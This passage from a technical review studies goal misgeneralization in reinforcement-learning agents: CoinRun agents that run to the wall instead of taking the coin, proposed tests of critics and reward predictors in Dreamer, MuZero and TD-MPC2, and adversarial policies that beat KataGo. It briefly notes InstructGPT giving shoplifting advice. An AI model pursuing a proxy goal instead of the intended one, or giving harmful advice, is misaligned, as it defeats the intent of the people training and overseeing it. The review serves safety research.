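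Most, but not all, of the published demonstrations used PPO. Shah and colleagues trained their CoinRun agent with V-MPO, another actor-critic method without a world model, and used it for two other games. In Monster Gridworld, an agent gains reward by collecting apples and loses reward when monsters catch it, and shields protect it from them. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields in 200-step episodes after the monsters were gone. In Tree Gridworld, where trees grow back more slowly when few are left, the agent became good at chopping and cut down nearly all the trees before it learned to hold back.

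Shah and colleagues' remaining examples are more varied. The agent that followed a misleading partner through colored spheres learned by reinforcement learning, but they do not specify the algorithm. Another example, the language model Gopher, involved no reinforcement learning. After seeing ten worked examples of arithmetic with two unknowns, it asked needless questions such as "What's 6?" when there were no unknowns. The language model InstructGPT gave advice on shoplifting, but they list it only as a possible example because the human raters may have preferred such answers in training. They also reinterpret several image classifiers as cases of goal misgeneralization, including one that recognized wolves by the snow around them.

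Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let a CoinRun agent trained with PPO ask an expert for help when its action probabilities showed it was uncertain. Over 1,000 test levels, the agent asked most often at the far right wall and rarely when it met a coin in the middle of a level. Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, found that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of goals. They suggest that subtle features of the surroundings determine which goal an agent follows at a given time, though they often could not explain the choice.

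| Source | Setting | What the agent pursued | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues | CoinRun | right-hand end of the level | PPO |
| Langosco and colleagues | Maze with cheese | upper right corner | PPO |
| Langosco and colleagues | Maze with a yellow line | yellow object | PPO |
| Langosco and colleagues | Keys and Chests | keys | PPO |
| Shah and colleagues | CoinRun | end of the level | V-MPO |
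| Shah and colleagues | Monster Gridworld | shields as well as apples | V-MPO |
| Shah and colleagues | Tree Gridworld | chopping as fast as possible | V-MPO |
| Shah and colleagues | Colored spheres | following the partner | reinforcement learning, algorithm not specified |
| Shah and colleagues | Arithmetic with Gopher | asking at least one question | examples in the prompt |
| Shah and colleagues | InstructGPT (possible case) | informative answers, even harmful ones | human preferences |
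| Shah and colleagues | Image classifiers | incidental cues such as snow | supervised learning |
| Ramanauskas and Şimşek | Small maze with a line | object visible in one color grid | PPO |
| Dorn and colleagues | Simple environment | a mixture of goals | unknown |
| Trinh and colleagues | CoinRun | right-hand end of the level | PPO |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Three grid games | corner, dish or keys | PPO |
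| Brown and Young | Mazes with two objects | objects with features of past goals | PPO |

### The missing tests on model-based agents

The table does not include Dreamer, MuZero or TD-MPC. A search found no crossed tests of Dreamer or MuZero, though one may exist under another description. So for now, any claim that these agents misgeneralize their goals, or that having a world model protects them from doing so, is an extrapolation from agents without world models.

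Abdel Sadek and colleagues' result about rare distinguishing levels applies to model-based agents too, because it covers any policy that comes close enough to the best return, however that policy was found. But it shows only that a wrong goal is possible. Which of the nearly best policies an agent learns depends on what its networks learn most easily, and that could well be different for an agent that has to reconstruct images or predict its own future states.

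A low score after a change in surroundings does not show that a model-based agent pursues a wrong goal, so the many experiments that found such scores do not fill the gap. Suppose that a Dreamer agent collects the coin in 30 of 100 test levels. In the other 70, it might have run past the coin to the wall, fallen into a pit, or stood still because the scene was unfamiliar. Only running past the coin to the wall is a sign of a wrong goal. The other failures could reflect a loss of skill, because a dynamics model can make bad predictions in scenes unlike those it learned from. Even the 30 successes are ambiguous until someone repeats the test with an invisible coin to measure how often the agent reaches it by accident.

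High scores can also be misleading. DreamerV3's results on ProcGen include CoinRun, but the standard game always puts the coin at the far right, even in levels the agent has never seen, so an agent that simply runs to the wall gets a full score. Experiments that change the agent's reward address a different question, which is how quickly it can adopt a new goal.

The missing test could use an existing game. Langosco and colleagues have published their modified levels, and DreamerV3 already plays the standard version. Researchers would train DreamerV3 with the coin at the wall, then move the coin and count how often the agent takes it, reaches the wall or does neither, once with the coin visible and once without.

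## Testing the critic

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives a general reason to suspect the critic. He considers a future agent built roughly like MuZero, with a learned world model, a planner and a critic, also called a learned value function. The agent chooses among plans by the values the critic assigns them. The reward shapes those values during training, but they can still differ from it, so even a perfect reward function would not settle what the agent tries to do. The critic starts with random weights, training adjusts them, and the weights alone determine how it values a plan. A programmer's note that the output is "supposed to" predict reward has no effect on it. Byrnes expects the predictions to be fairly accurate in familiar situations and probably inaccurate in unfamiliar ones.

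He lists several causes, and the one that matters in CoinRun is ambiguity, because a reward for the coin and a reward for the wall fit every training level equally well. He also points out that the reward function and the critic take different inputs. The game's code checks whether the character touches the coin, while the critic receives only the agent's internal state.

When Byrnes wrote that the value function might differ from the reward function, a commenter replied that it ought to differ. Suppose an agent earns reward for being high up. At the top of a slide its reward is high, but the value of being there is low, because the agent will soon be at the bottom. The proper question is therefore whether the critic's values match the return that the reward implies. For an agent that follows a fixed policy, they do if they satisfy the Bellman equation in every state,

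$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma V(s')\right]$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Byrnes accepted the correction and changed his wording to the sum of rewards. The commenter also thought that accuracy on average was too weak a standard, and that a critic should almost never be catastrophically wrong. A CoinRun critic that responds only to the wall meets the weaker standard on the training levels and fails the stronger one once someone moves the coin.

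The argument applies most directly to agents that use the critic while they act, such as TD-MPC2, which normally plans three steps ahead. If a robot earns the same reward at every step and $\gamma$ is 0.99, those three steps account for about 3 percent of the discounted return, and the critic's estimate makes up the other 97 percent of a plan's score.

### Reading the critic on matched states

A critic outputs a number for any state, so an experimenter can test it without waiting for the agent to act. In CoinRun, the experimenter would prepare matched images with and without a coin, at the right-hand wall and away from it, and keep everything else as similar as possible. Two differences then summarize what the critic responds to:

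$$\Delta_{\text{coin}} = V(\text{coin, no wall}) - V(\text{no coin, no wall})$$

$$\Delta_{\text{wall}} = V(\text{no coin, wall}) - V(\text{no coin, no wall})$$

If the critic has learned to value coins, $\Delta_{\text{coin}}$ should be clearly positive and $\Delta_{\text{wall}}$ should be negative. The image shows only the part of the level around the character, so when neither coin nor wall is in view, the coin is probably still ahead, whereas at a bare wall there is no coin left to reach. If the critic has learned to value the wall instead, $\Delta_{\text{coin}}$ will be near zero and $\Delta_{\text{wall}}$ will be positive.

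To find out whether the values are correct, the experimenter has to compare them with returns measured by running the agent. Ye and Elsheikh (2026), in *DPMPC*, describe a procedure for simulated robots that would also suit a game. They let the agent act and record 50 states, 20 steps apart. Then they reset the simulator to each of these states, run the agent from there to the end of the episode 50 times, and average the discounted returns to get a reference value $G(s)$. Their measure of error is

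$$100 \times \frac{\sum_i \left|V(s_i) - G(s_i)\right|}{\sum_i G(s_i)}$$

The test would need a few changes for CoinRun. An agent that misses the coin earns nothing, so percentage errors could have a denominator close to zero, and plain differences would be safer. Each run earns either 0 or nearly 10, so an average over 50 runs has a standard error of up to about 0.7. That is precise enough to tell a worthless state from a valuable one, but not to detect small differences. The critic's output may also be in different units from the game's score. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on normalized rewards, so anyone testing those critics would first have to work out the scale on ordinary training levels.

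### Whose return does the critic estimate?

A critic normally estimates the return of the agent's own policy, so its values are easy to misread. If the policy runs past coins, the agent will get almost no reward even when a coin is nearby, and a critic that gives this state a low value is accurate. The low value reflects the policy's wrong goal, and replacing the critic's estimate with the agent's true expected return would change nothing.

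The table shows the correct values at $\gamma = 0.999$ for an agent that ignores coins and runs to the wall, and for the best possible agent. It leaves out coins that the first agent hits by accident.

| State | Return of the agent that ignores coins | Best possible return |
|---|---|---|
| Coin 20 steps away, in the middle of the level | about 0 | 9.8 |
| At the wall, coin beside it | about 10 | about 10 |
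| At the wall, coin 200 steps back | about 0 | 8.2 |
| At the wall, no coin anywhere in the level | 0 | 0 |

Only the second and last rows have the same correct value for both agents. A high value at a wall in a level without a coin is an error whichever policy the critic is meant to describe. The experimenter should therefore remove the coin rather than move it, because a high value at the wall could be correct if the agent could still go back for the coin.

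For the other rows, the experimenter needs to measure returns from both the agent under test and an agent that reliably collects coins, such as one trained with coins in random places. If the critic's estimates match only the tested agent's returns, the critic is correctly estimating the value of its own policy. If they match neither agent's returns, the critic itself is wrong.

### What the CoinRun critic responds to

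Langosco and colleagues recorded the critic's output for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The average value was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

They conclude that the critic values the proxy instead of the coin. They did not compare its output with measured returns, but the table above shows which part of their result supports the conclusion. The coin's lack of effect in the middle of a level is weak evidence, since this agent earns little from coins there. The comparison at the end of the level is much stronger evidence. Even an agent that ignores coins collects one placed beside the wall, and it gets nothing when the coin is absent. The correct values for these two kinds of image therefore differ by nearly the whole reward for this agent, yet the critic gave both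 about the same value.

A small effect of the coin could still have gone undetected, because the critic's values also vary with the obstacles in view, which widens the margin of error around each average. Comparing the values for the same image with a coin drawn in and with it erased would detect a weaker response.

Langosco and colleagues also made attribution maps, which show how strongly each pixel influences the critic. They calculated the gradient of the critic's output with respect to the pixels, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed very slightly, and blurred the result. In both training and test levels, the maps highlighted the end wall strongly, and sometimes the coin, enemies and buzzsaws. The gradient's sign was hard to interpret, because a deadly buzzsaw could appear to raise the value, so they relied only on its size. They conclude that the wall appears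 more important than the coin, but that the coin may matter somewhat too. A gradient also describes only tiny changes, and a critic could respond strongly to the removal of a coin but hardly at all to a slight change in its color.

An earlier account of the project had used more elaborate interpretability tools. These pick out directions in the network's internal activity that matter for the critic and then show images that activate each direction strongly. Jacob Hilton, who had worked on such tools for CoinRun, agreed that the agent was heading for the end of the level, but raised several objections to this analysis:

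- The agent had trained on the original CoinRun, while the test levels came from the later ProcGen version, which lacks some gray squares in the corner of the screen. The test images were therefore more unfamiliar than the experimenters may have realized.
- The experimenters used the modified levels both to select the important directions and to measure their influence. A direction for coins might still have had some influence there, but too little to be selected. Hilton suggested selecting the directions on unmodified levels.
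- If the coin had lost influence, the early layers might have responded to it less, or the later layers might have given that response less weight in the value. Hilton thought that both had probably happened.
- The example images are the most extreme ones for each direction. Coins could appear in most of them even if the direction gave coins only a little weight.

The first, second and last objections do not seem to affect the measurement with 950 images, because Langosco and colleagues took both their training and test levels from ProcGen and read the critic's final output without selecting any directions. The third objection still applies, because the coin may barely affect the encoder's output. The measurement shows that the critic's output is wrong, but not whether the error comes from the critic's own layers or from the encoder. It also doesn't show that the actor got its goal from the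 critic, especially as the actor's behavior does not match the critic's output when the character can pass through the end wall.

### Value errors in TD-MPC2

Researchers have measured critic errors much more thoroughly in TD-MPC2 and its relatives. In these agents, "the agent's own policy" is ambiguous. The planner chooses the actions, but the critic learns from targets that assume the policy prior $p$ will act from the next step on:

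$$Q(z,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q(z', p(z'))$$

The critic therefore estimates the return of an agent that never actually plays. Ye and Elsheikh separate the resulting error into two parts. Writing $\pi$ for the planner's behavior and $\hat V$ for the critic's estimate,

$$\hat V(z) - V^{\pi}(z) = \underbrace{\hat V(z) - V^{p}(z)}_{\text{estimation error}} + \underbrace{V^{p}(z) - V^{\pi}(z)}_{\text{actor-divergence bias}}$$

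The first part is the critic's error in estimating the policy prior's expected return. The second is the difference between the prior's expected return and the planner's, which would remain even if the critic's estimate were perfect.

Lin and colleagues ran the policy prior by itself for 100 episodes and compared its average return with the critic's estimate. The critic overestimated the return by 15 percent in a task where a one-legged robot has to stand, and by 231 percent in one where a simulated dog has to trot. For a humanoid with 61 controls, it overestimated by 746 percent in a sliding task and by 2,159 percent in a running task, where the estimate was more than twenty times the true return. The errors in the harder tasks did not shrink toward zero as training went on. Some of these percentages may be so high because the prior earns little return, which makes even a moderate error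 large by comparison.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) give evidence about the second part in *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control*. In an easy walking-robot task, TD-MPC2's prior did about as well as its planner. In humanoid and dog running, the planner did well while the prior hardly improved. In these two hard tasks, the margin by which the planner's final choice outscored the prior's suggestions also kept growing during training.

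The two parts of the error can have opposite signs. Lin and colleagues found value estimates that were too high for the prior, but a prior that does worse than the planner lowers the estimate relative to the planner's return. A critic's estimate could be close to the planner's return because two large errors partly cancel. Comparing the estimate with the actual returns of both policies would reveal this.

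### Why the errors persist

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training tends to correct an inflated value, because the agent is drawn to the overrated state and finds less reward there than predicted. Lin and colleagues use a small example to show how a planner can prevent this. An agent moves through a graph of six states, two of which are end points, and the critic overrates one end point. Starting on the left, a planner that looks one step ahead correctly goes to the other end point and collects a reward of 10. It never visits the overrated one, so the error stays. When the agent later starts on the right, the error leads it to the worse end point. An agent that followed the critic without planning would have gone there early on, and training would have corrected the value.

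In CoinRun, a critic that overrates bare walls would keep its error for a different reason. No training level ends at a bare wall, so no amount of exploration could correct the value.

Lin and colleagues also prove a limit on how much such errors can cost. Let $V^*$ be the best possible return, $V^{\pi_H}$ the return of a planner that looks $H$ steps ahead, $\epsilon_m$ the largest error of the dynamics model, $\epsilon_p$ the planner's failure to find the best sequence, and $\epsilon$ the largest error of the critic about the policy prior. In the long run,

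$$\left|V^* - V^{\pi_H}\right| \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma^H}\left[C(\epsilon_m) + \frac{\epsilon_p}{2} + \frac{\gamma^H(1+\gamma^2)}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\epsilon\right]$$

where $C$ grows in proportion to the model's error. In words, the planner's shortfall cannot exceed a weighted sum of three separate contributions, from the model, the search and the critic. This separation is useful for tracing faults, because it means that a perfect dynamics model would leave the critic's contribution untouched. As a numerical guarantee, the limit is nearly worthless. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $H = 3$, the weight on the critic's error is about 1.3 million, whereas the highest possible return is only 100 times the highest reward for one step. The theorem also takes the reward function as known, so it has no term for a faulty reward predictor.

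Another of their theorems sets an upper bound on how far the planner's return can exceed the prior's from one round of training to the next. They take this as a sign that errors accumulate, but the bound shows only that errors could accumulate. The measured overestimation is better evidence that they do.

### Remedies from 2025 and 2026

Most of the remedies bring the policy prior closer to the planner. Lin and colleagues add one term to the prior's training loss:

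$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\left[Q(s,a) - \alpha \log p(a|s) + \beta \log \mu(a|s)\right]$$

The first two terms are TD-MPC2's usual loss for the prior. The new term favors actions that are probable under $\mu$, the planner's past behavior, so the critic evaluates fewer actions that never occur in its training data. The change takes fewer than ten lines of code. It reduced the overestimation in all four tasks and more than doubled TD-MPC2's average score on a set of humanoid tasks. A version of the prior that only copied the planner and ignored the critic did nearly as well in two test tasks, which suggests that the main benefit came from staying close to familiar actions.

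BMPC, a method from Wang, Guo and colleagues, also trains the prior to imitate the planner. The planner's past choices go out of date as the agent improves, and replanning all of them would be slow, so BMPC refreshes only a small share at a time. A related method, BOOM, gives more weight to planner actions that the critic rates highly.

Ye and Elsheikh argue that these methods cannot remove the mismatch completely because their priors are bell-shaped distributions. They give the example of a pendulum that can swing up equally well in either direction. From one state, their planner chose one extreme action in 52 of 100 runs and the opposite extreme in 48. A single bell curve fitted to these choices would be centered between them, where returns are lowest. Their own method, DPMPC, uses a diffusion model, which can represent several separate peaks. Measured against the planner's return in the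 humanoid running task, the critics had these average errors, in percent:

| Method | 0.4 million steps | 1.2 million steps | 2 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMPC | 82.4 | 54.6 | 75.9 |
| BOOM | 69.3 | 59.0 | 29.4 |
| DPMPC | about 51 | 6.5 | 6.8 |

These numbers can't be compared with the 2,159 percent that Lin and colleagues found, because that figure refers to the prior's return. Each of the numbers here is an average of only three training runs, and BMPC's results varied widely. In dog running, an easier task by this measure, all three methods ended with errors of about 10 percent or less.

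Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias (2026), in *Beyond Policy Alignment*, change the critic's training and use as well. Their method, PL-MPC, trains the critic on up to three steps of observed reward before relying on its own estimate, and gives the prior more reason to copy actions from successful episodes. It also makes the planner more cautious about uncertain values. Like TD-MPC2, the agent has several critics that learn in parallel. PL-MPC takes the standard deviation $u$ of their estimates at the end of a plan and subtracts a penalty:

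$$V_{\text{end}} = Q(z_H, p(z_H)) - \eta(u)\,u$$

The factor $\eta(u)$ rises when the critics disagree more than usual. PL-MPC had a higher average score than Lin and colleagues' method in a difficult balancing task (387 versus 98) and in hurdling (466 versus 199), with a large spread between runs. It scored lower in humanoid running (658 versus 852).

### Why these are not yet wrong goals

All these measurements come from the agents' training tasks. They show that a critic can misjudge the expected return, but it produces a wrong goal only if it ranks the wrong outcomes highest. If a critic overestimates every state's value by the same amount $c$, the score of every plan rises by $\gamma^H c$ and the planner's choice stays the same. An inflated critic can also distort the ranking, as in the example with six states, but the result there is a lower score, not competent pursuit of another goal.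 None of these studies included a proxy goal or a crossed test.

The remedies would probably not prevent a wrong goal either. If the planner and the prior both run to the wall, they already agree, so bringing them closer together would not correct the goal. More steps of observed reward would not help in training levels where the coin is always at the wall. The penalty for disagreement could help if the critics gave different values to a bare wall. But they learned from the same levels with the same kind of network, so they may well give it the same wrong value. Boyalakuntla and colleagues treat disagreement only as a stand-in for uncertainty and do not assume that it measures the error.

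To test TD-MPC2 for a wrong goal, an experimenter would need a robot task in which two possible goals coincide during training, as the coin and the wall do. For example, a colored target could always be in the same corner. The experimenter would then move the target and compare the critic's values for the target and the empty corner with the returns of both the planner and the prior.

### KataGo: wrong values with exact rules

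The Go program KataGo has no learned dynamics model that could cause its mistakes. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo uses a tree search, as MuZero does, but it computes the position after each move from the rules of Go. The rules also determine the winner, so KataGo has no learned reward predictor. It does learn a network with two outputs, a policy that suggests moves and a value that estimates the chance of winning.

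Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to exploit a fixed copy of KataGo, using about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent loses to human amateurs, but it lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures it. It won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search. When KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, which makes it much stronger than the best humans, the opponent still won 97.3 percent of games. When KataGo ran 10 million simulations per move, which would take over an hour on a high-end home computer, the opponent won 72 percent of 50 games.

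In the games it lost, KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99 percent for most of the game. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before the capture, though in some games it swung wildly first. More search made the estimates in decisive positions more accurate but did not remove the weakness. Exact predictions of future positions are evidently not enough when the values at the end of the search are wrong, and the same should hold for MuZero with a perfect dynamics model.

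As in CoinRun, interpreting KataGo's values requires knowing whose return they estimate. The value output learns to predict who wins when KataGo plays against itself. If a copy of KataGo would also overlook the danger to the ring, a 99 percent estimate of winning might be roughly right for a game between copies but badly wrong against this opponent. Letting two copies finish the game from the critical positions would show how much of the error comes from the choice of opponent.

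This is a capability failure, even though KataGo remains superhuman in ordinary games. It loses here because it misjudges whether a group of stones can survive, and nothing suggests that it is pursuing another goal, such as building rings. The case does show that a value estimate can be confidently wrong in unusual positions while the rest of the agent works well, which is one condition for a wrong goal in the critic.

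Part of the error may lie in the encoder, the shared layers that feed both the policy and value outputs, rather than in the value output itself. Wang, Gleave and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity in two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one without. The activity was fairly similar up to layer 25, but a few channels diverged strongly in layer 26. Later training against the attack changed these same channels.

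### Attempts to correct KataGo's values

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 percent of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attack soon stopped working. With further training, however, the opponent won 47 percent of games against an updated KataGo that used 4,096 simulations per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defense again after KataGo had trained on more of these positions. A new attacker won 56 percent of games against a version from May 2024, even when KataGo used 65,536 simulations per move. They also tried nine rounds in which KataGo and the attacker took turns training against each other. The final KataGo usually beat the attackers from earlier rounds, but the last attacker beat it in 42 percent of games at the same level of search. To people, the new rings looked much like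 the old ones and were no harder to defend against.

For their third defense, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's, which might assess groups by a local rule that fails for large rings. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board more directly. The program still lost 78 percent of games to an adapted attacker and misjudged rings even on small boards. They consider self-play training a likely cause, because an agent that only plays opponents like itself may never have to learn about such positions.

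Rare positions can also cause errors without an adversary. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) found inaccurate values in a problem built on *ishinoshita*, a pattern in which a player sacrifices stones to capture some of the opponent's. The paper suggests that the training games contained too few examples of this pattern. For CoinRun, the corresponding remedy is to place some coins away from the wall during training. But the experience with KataGo suggests testing the retrained critic on coin positions and level layouts that the added examples did not cover.

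## Testing the reward predictor

Dreamer, MuZero and TD-MPC2, unlike KataGo, have to learn which steps earn a reward. They learn this from the same experience that trains the critic, so in CoinRun the reward predictor, like the critic, could respond to the wall instead of the coin and still fit every training level.

How far such an error spreads depends on the agent. In the original Dreamer, described in *Dream to Control* (2019), the critic and the actor learn entirely from predicted rewards, so the error reaches both. DreamerV3 still relies mostly on predicted rewards. In TD-MPC, the critic learns from real rewards, so the error distorts only the planner's scores for the next few steps. PlaNet has no critic and chooses its actions by predicted reward alone.

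The reward predictor can fail even on the training task. If a reward of $r$ arrives at one step and the predictor forecasts it a step late, the squared errors at the two steps add up to $2r^2$. Forecasting no reward at all gives a squared error of only $r^2$. Lee, Abbeel and Lee (2023) argue in *DreamSmooth* that this difference leads predictors to ignore rare rewards, and found that DreamerV3's predictor often did. In one task, a simulated robot had to push a block into a bin, push another off the table and then press a button. The predictor did not reliably detect the reward for the second block, and the agent got stuck after the first. An observer might have concluded that the agent's goal was just to put the first block in the bin.

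Lee and colleagues then smoothed each reward over neighboring steps, so that a forecast slightly early or late was penalized less, and left the rest of the agent unchanged. DreamerV3 improved in three of four tasks with rare rewards. In the fourth, the survival game Crafter, the new predictor detected rewards more accurately for 15 of 19 achievements, yet two of the three kinds of smoothing lowered the agent's score. Lee and colleagues suspect the predictor had also begun to forecast rewards where there were none. Changing only what the reward predictor learns can thus improve or worsen the agent's behavior.

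More data would not help with cues that always occur together. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, measured how fast the two kinds of prediction improve in a synthetic control task. Ten times as much data cut the reward predictor's error about ninefold, but the dynamics model's by only about 22 percent. This might suggest that the reward predictor is the lesser worry. However, they measured the errors on new steps of the same kind as the training steps, and a predictor that responds to the wall would pass that check in CoinRun. They also prove, for a simple method of training policies, that averaging over more trajectories removes random noise in the rewards but not a systematic bias $b$. The expected update to the policy becomes

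$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde g] = \nabla_\theta J + \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, b(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

where $J$ is the true expected return and $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights. The second term pushes the policy toward whatever the predictor overrates.

### Querying, mapping and replacing the predictor

The test has three steps, and the simplest is to query the predictor on crossed states. In CoinRun, the experimenter records short stretches of play in which the character touches a coin or not, at the wall or away from it. At least three rules would fit the training levels:

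| State | Reward in the game | Rule "coin" | Rule "wall" | Rule "coin and wall together" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touching a coin beside the wall | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Touching a coin in the middle of the level | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| At a bare wall | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Neither coin nor wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last rule is easy to forget. A planner using it would find no reward anywhere in a level with the coin in the middle, so the agent might wander and look incompetent.

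Predicted rewards are easier to interpret than a critic's values, because the reward for a step doesn't depend on what the agent does afterwards. The experimenter should still check first, on ordinary training levels, that the predictor doesn't miss rare rewards altogether. Dreamer's internal state includes a memory, so the input should be a stretch of play rather than a single image. The predictor may place a reward slightly early or late, so the experimenter should add up the predictions over a few steps around the moment of contact.

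The second step is to map the predictions across a whole level. The experimenter places the character at every reachable position, queries the predictor each time and colors the position by the predicted reward. If the level has a coin in the middle, a correct map has one bright spot, and if the level has no coin, the map is blank. A map can reveal false rewards in places that nobody thought to check. But a planner also queries the predictor on imagined states, which may be unlike any real one, so the experimenter should also record the predictions along imagined paths.

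The third step is to replace the predictor with the true reward function and see whether the agent's behavior changes. This is difficult because the game computes rewards from its own variables, while the planner uses learned internal states. Running each candidate plan in a copy of the game would give exact rewards, but it would also bypass the dynamics model's mistakes. A better substitute is a new predictor trained on levels with coins in random places, with the encoder and dynamics model frozen so that only the predictor changes. If no such predictor can learn to detect the coin, the encoder has probably discarded the information about it.

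In an agent that plans while it acts, the new reward predictor can replace the old one after training. The character should then start within a few steps of the coin, so that the planner's imagined sequences can reach it. If they ended before the coin, the outcome would depend on the critic, and even a perfect reward predictor would not change it.

Dreamer's actor has to be retrained with the new predictor. Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, show that this is practical. They kept DreamerV3's trained encoder and dynamics model, reset the reward predictor, critic and actor, and trained these three for 5,000 updates before the agent gathered new experience. They weren't looking for the source of a wrong goal and didn't compare the old and new predictors. In Craftax, a fast version of Crafter, they found that agents given 500,000 updates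 in imagination started out no better than agents given 50,000 and then adapted significantly worse. A fair comparison should therefore give the actor the same number of updates with each predictor.

### When a better dynamics model makes things worse

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* uses PlaNet to illustrate how an agent can contain an explicit goal. If PlaNet's reward predictor responds reliably to some outcome, that outcome is the agent's goal in a fairly literal sense. The dynamics model affects how well the agent achieves its goal, but not which outcome it pursues. This is why, as the paper warns, a better dynamics model can make goal misgeneralization worse.

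This example uses invented numbers to show the effect. An agent chooses among four plans. One leads to a coin worth 10, one to a bare wall worth 0, and two into pits worth 0. The agent's reward predictor has learned to associate reward with the wall instead of the coin, so it predicts 10 for the wall and 0 for everything else. With some probability, the dynamics model predicts all four outcomes correctly. Otherwise, its predictions are so inaccurate that the planner in effect picks a plan at random.

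| Correct forecasts | Ends in a pit | Ends at the wall | Gets the coin | Average reward | Average reward with a correct reward predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 40% | 20% | 2 | 4 |
| 80% | 10% | 85% | 5% | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 | 10 |

As the dynamics model improves, the agent falls into fewer pits but earns less reward, because it had been getting the coin only by mistake. With a correct reward predictor, the same improvement raises its reward from 4 to 10.

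The argument holds only if the bias makes the predictor rank the wrong outcome highest. If the predictor forecast a reward of 6 for the wall and 8 for the coin, a better dynamics model would help. A better model would also help if the path to the wall passed through the coin, since the agent would then collect the coin on the way. The paper offers the argument as a possibility and reports no experiment on it.

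A bound by Timor and colleagues separates the two errors in a similar way. For any fixed policy, the difference between its real return $J$ and its return $\hat J$ in the learned model satisfies

$$\left|J - \hat J\right| \le \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}}{1-\gamma} + C\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$ are the largest errors of the reward predictor and the dynamics model, and $C$ depends on how sharply the environment and the policy respond to small changes. A perfect dynamics model does not reduce the first term. The bound is loose (in 525 numerical checks it was typically about 65 times the actual difference). It applies to the value of a given policy and does not cover the planner's choice between policies, which causes the harm in the example.

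### Two targets and a changed reward

The most direct evidence about reward predictors in model-based agents comes from a test called Local Change Adaptation, or LoCA. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) adapted it from experiments that neuroscientists use to detect planning in people and rodents. The environment has two targets at opposite ends. In task A, the first target gives a reward of 4 and the second gives 2. In task B, the first target's reward drops to 1 and the second's stays at 2. All other steps give no reward, and the rules of movement are the same in both tasks.

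The agent first trains on task A from starting points throughout the space until it has mastered the task. Then the reward changes, and the agent trains only in a small zone around the first target. It can enter this zone but not leave it, so it observes the first target's new reward of 1 without visiting the rest of the space. In the third phase, it trains on task B from starting points throughout the space.

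From most starting points the best choice has switched to the second target. An agent that plans well could work this out without leaving the zone, because it already knows how to reach the second target and what it pays. Van Seijen and colleagues measured failure with the LoCA regret, computed in the third phase:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_{i}(1-f_i)\,\Delta$$

$f_i$ is the share of episodes in the $i$-th evaluation that end at the second target within a time limit, and $\Delta$ is the number of training steps between evaluations. An agent that has fully adapted before the third phase starts has a regret of 0. In a small grid, a planner that stored its model in a table had a regret of 0, even when it learned slowly. Sarsa, an algorithm that learns action values without a model, had a regret of about 14,900 steps.

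Van Seijen and colleagues then tested MuZero on a version of Mountain Car, in which a cart with a weak engine has to climb a hill. The first target was the hilltop, and the second was standing almost still at the bottom. MuZero's regret was 2,240 steps with the best settings they tried and up to 6,120 with others, while Sarsa's was 7,300. So MuZero applied some of the new information, but far from all of it, to places it hadn't revisited. PlaNet could not learn the original task, probably because reaching a target took 80 to 120 steps, so they could not test how well it adapted to the change.

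### PlaNet and DreamerV2

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, simplified the test because almost any algorithm can relearn in the third phase, when it sees the whole space again, so the speed of relearning reveals little about planning. They instead check whether the agent comes close to the best possible return during the second phase, when it trains only in the zone but is also evaluated from starting points outside it. They draw no conclusion about an agent that never masters task A.

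Wan and colleagues applied this to PlaNet and to DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3. The agents controlled a two-jointed arm, saw it as a 64 by 64 pixel image, and earned reward for every step that its tip was on one of two targets in opposite corners. Both agents learned from a replay buffer, a store of past experience sampled at random during training. In one condition, they kept the buffer's contents when the reward changed. In the other, they emptied the buffer and refilled it with 50 episodes of random movement, all inside the zone.

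Neither agent adapted in either condition. With the old buffer, both also did poorly in the third phase, and DreamerV2 kept going to the worse target even after much longer training.

PlaNet has no critic or policy that could preserve the old goal, so either its world model was wrong or its planner failed to use it. DreamerV2's result with the emptied buffer is harder to attribute. Dreamer starts its imagined trajectories from stored states, so its actor was no longer trained outside the zone and might have performed badly there even with a perfect reward predictor.

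### What the reward maps revealed

Wan and colleagues plotted the predicted reward for each position of the arm's tip at the end of each phase. With the old buffer, the predicted reward at the first target was still too high at the end of the third phase. With the emptied buffer, the first target had the correct value of 1, but the predictions for the rest of the space were completely wrong, and the agent had forgotten the second target.

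Both errors follow from how the predictor learns. If a share $p$ of the buffer's samples from the first target are old, a predictor trained on squared error will settle near their average:

$$4p + 1\,(1-p) = 1 + 3p$$

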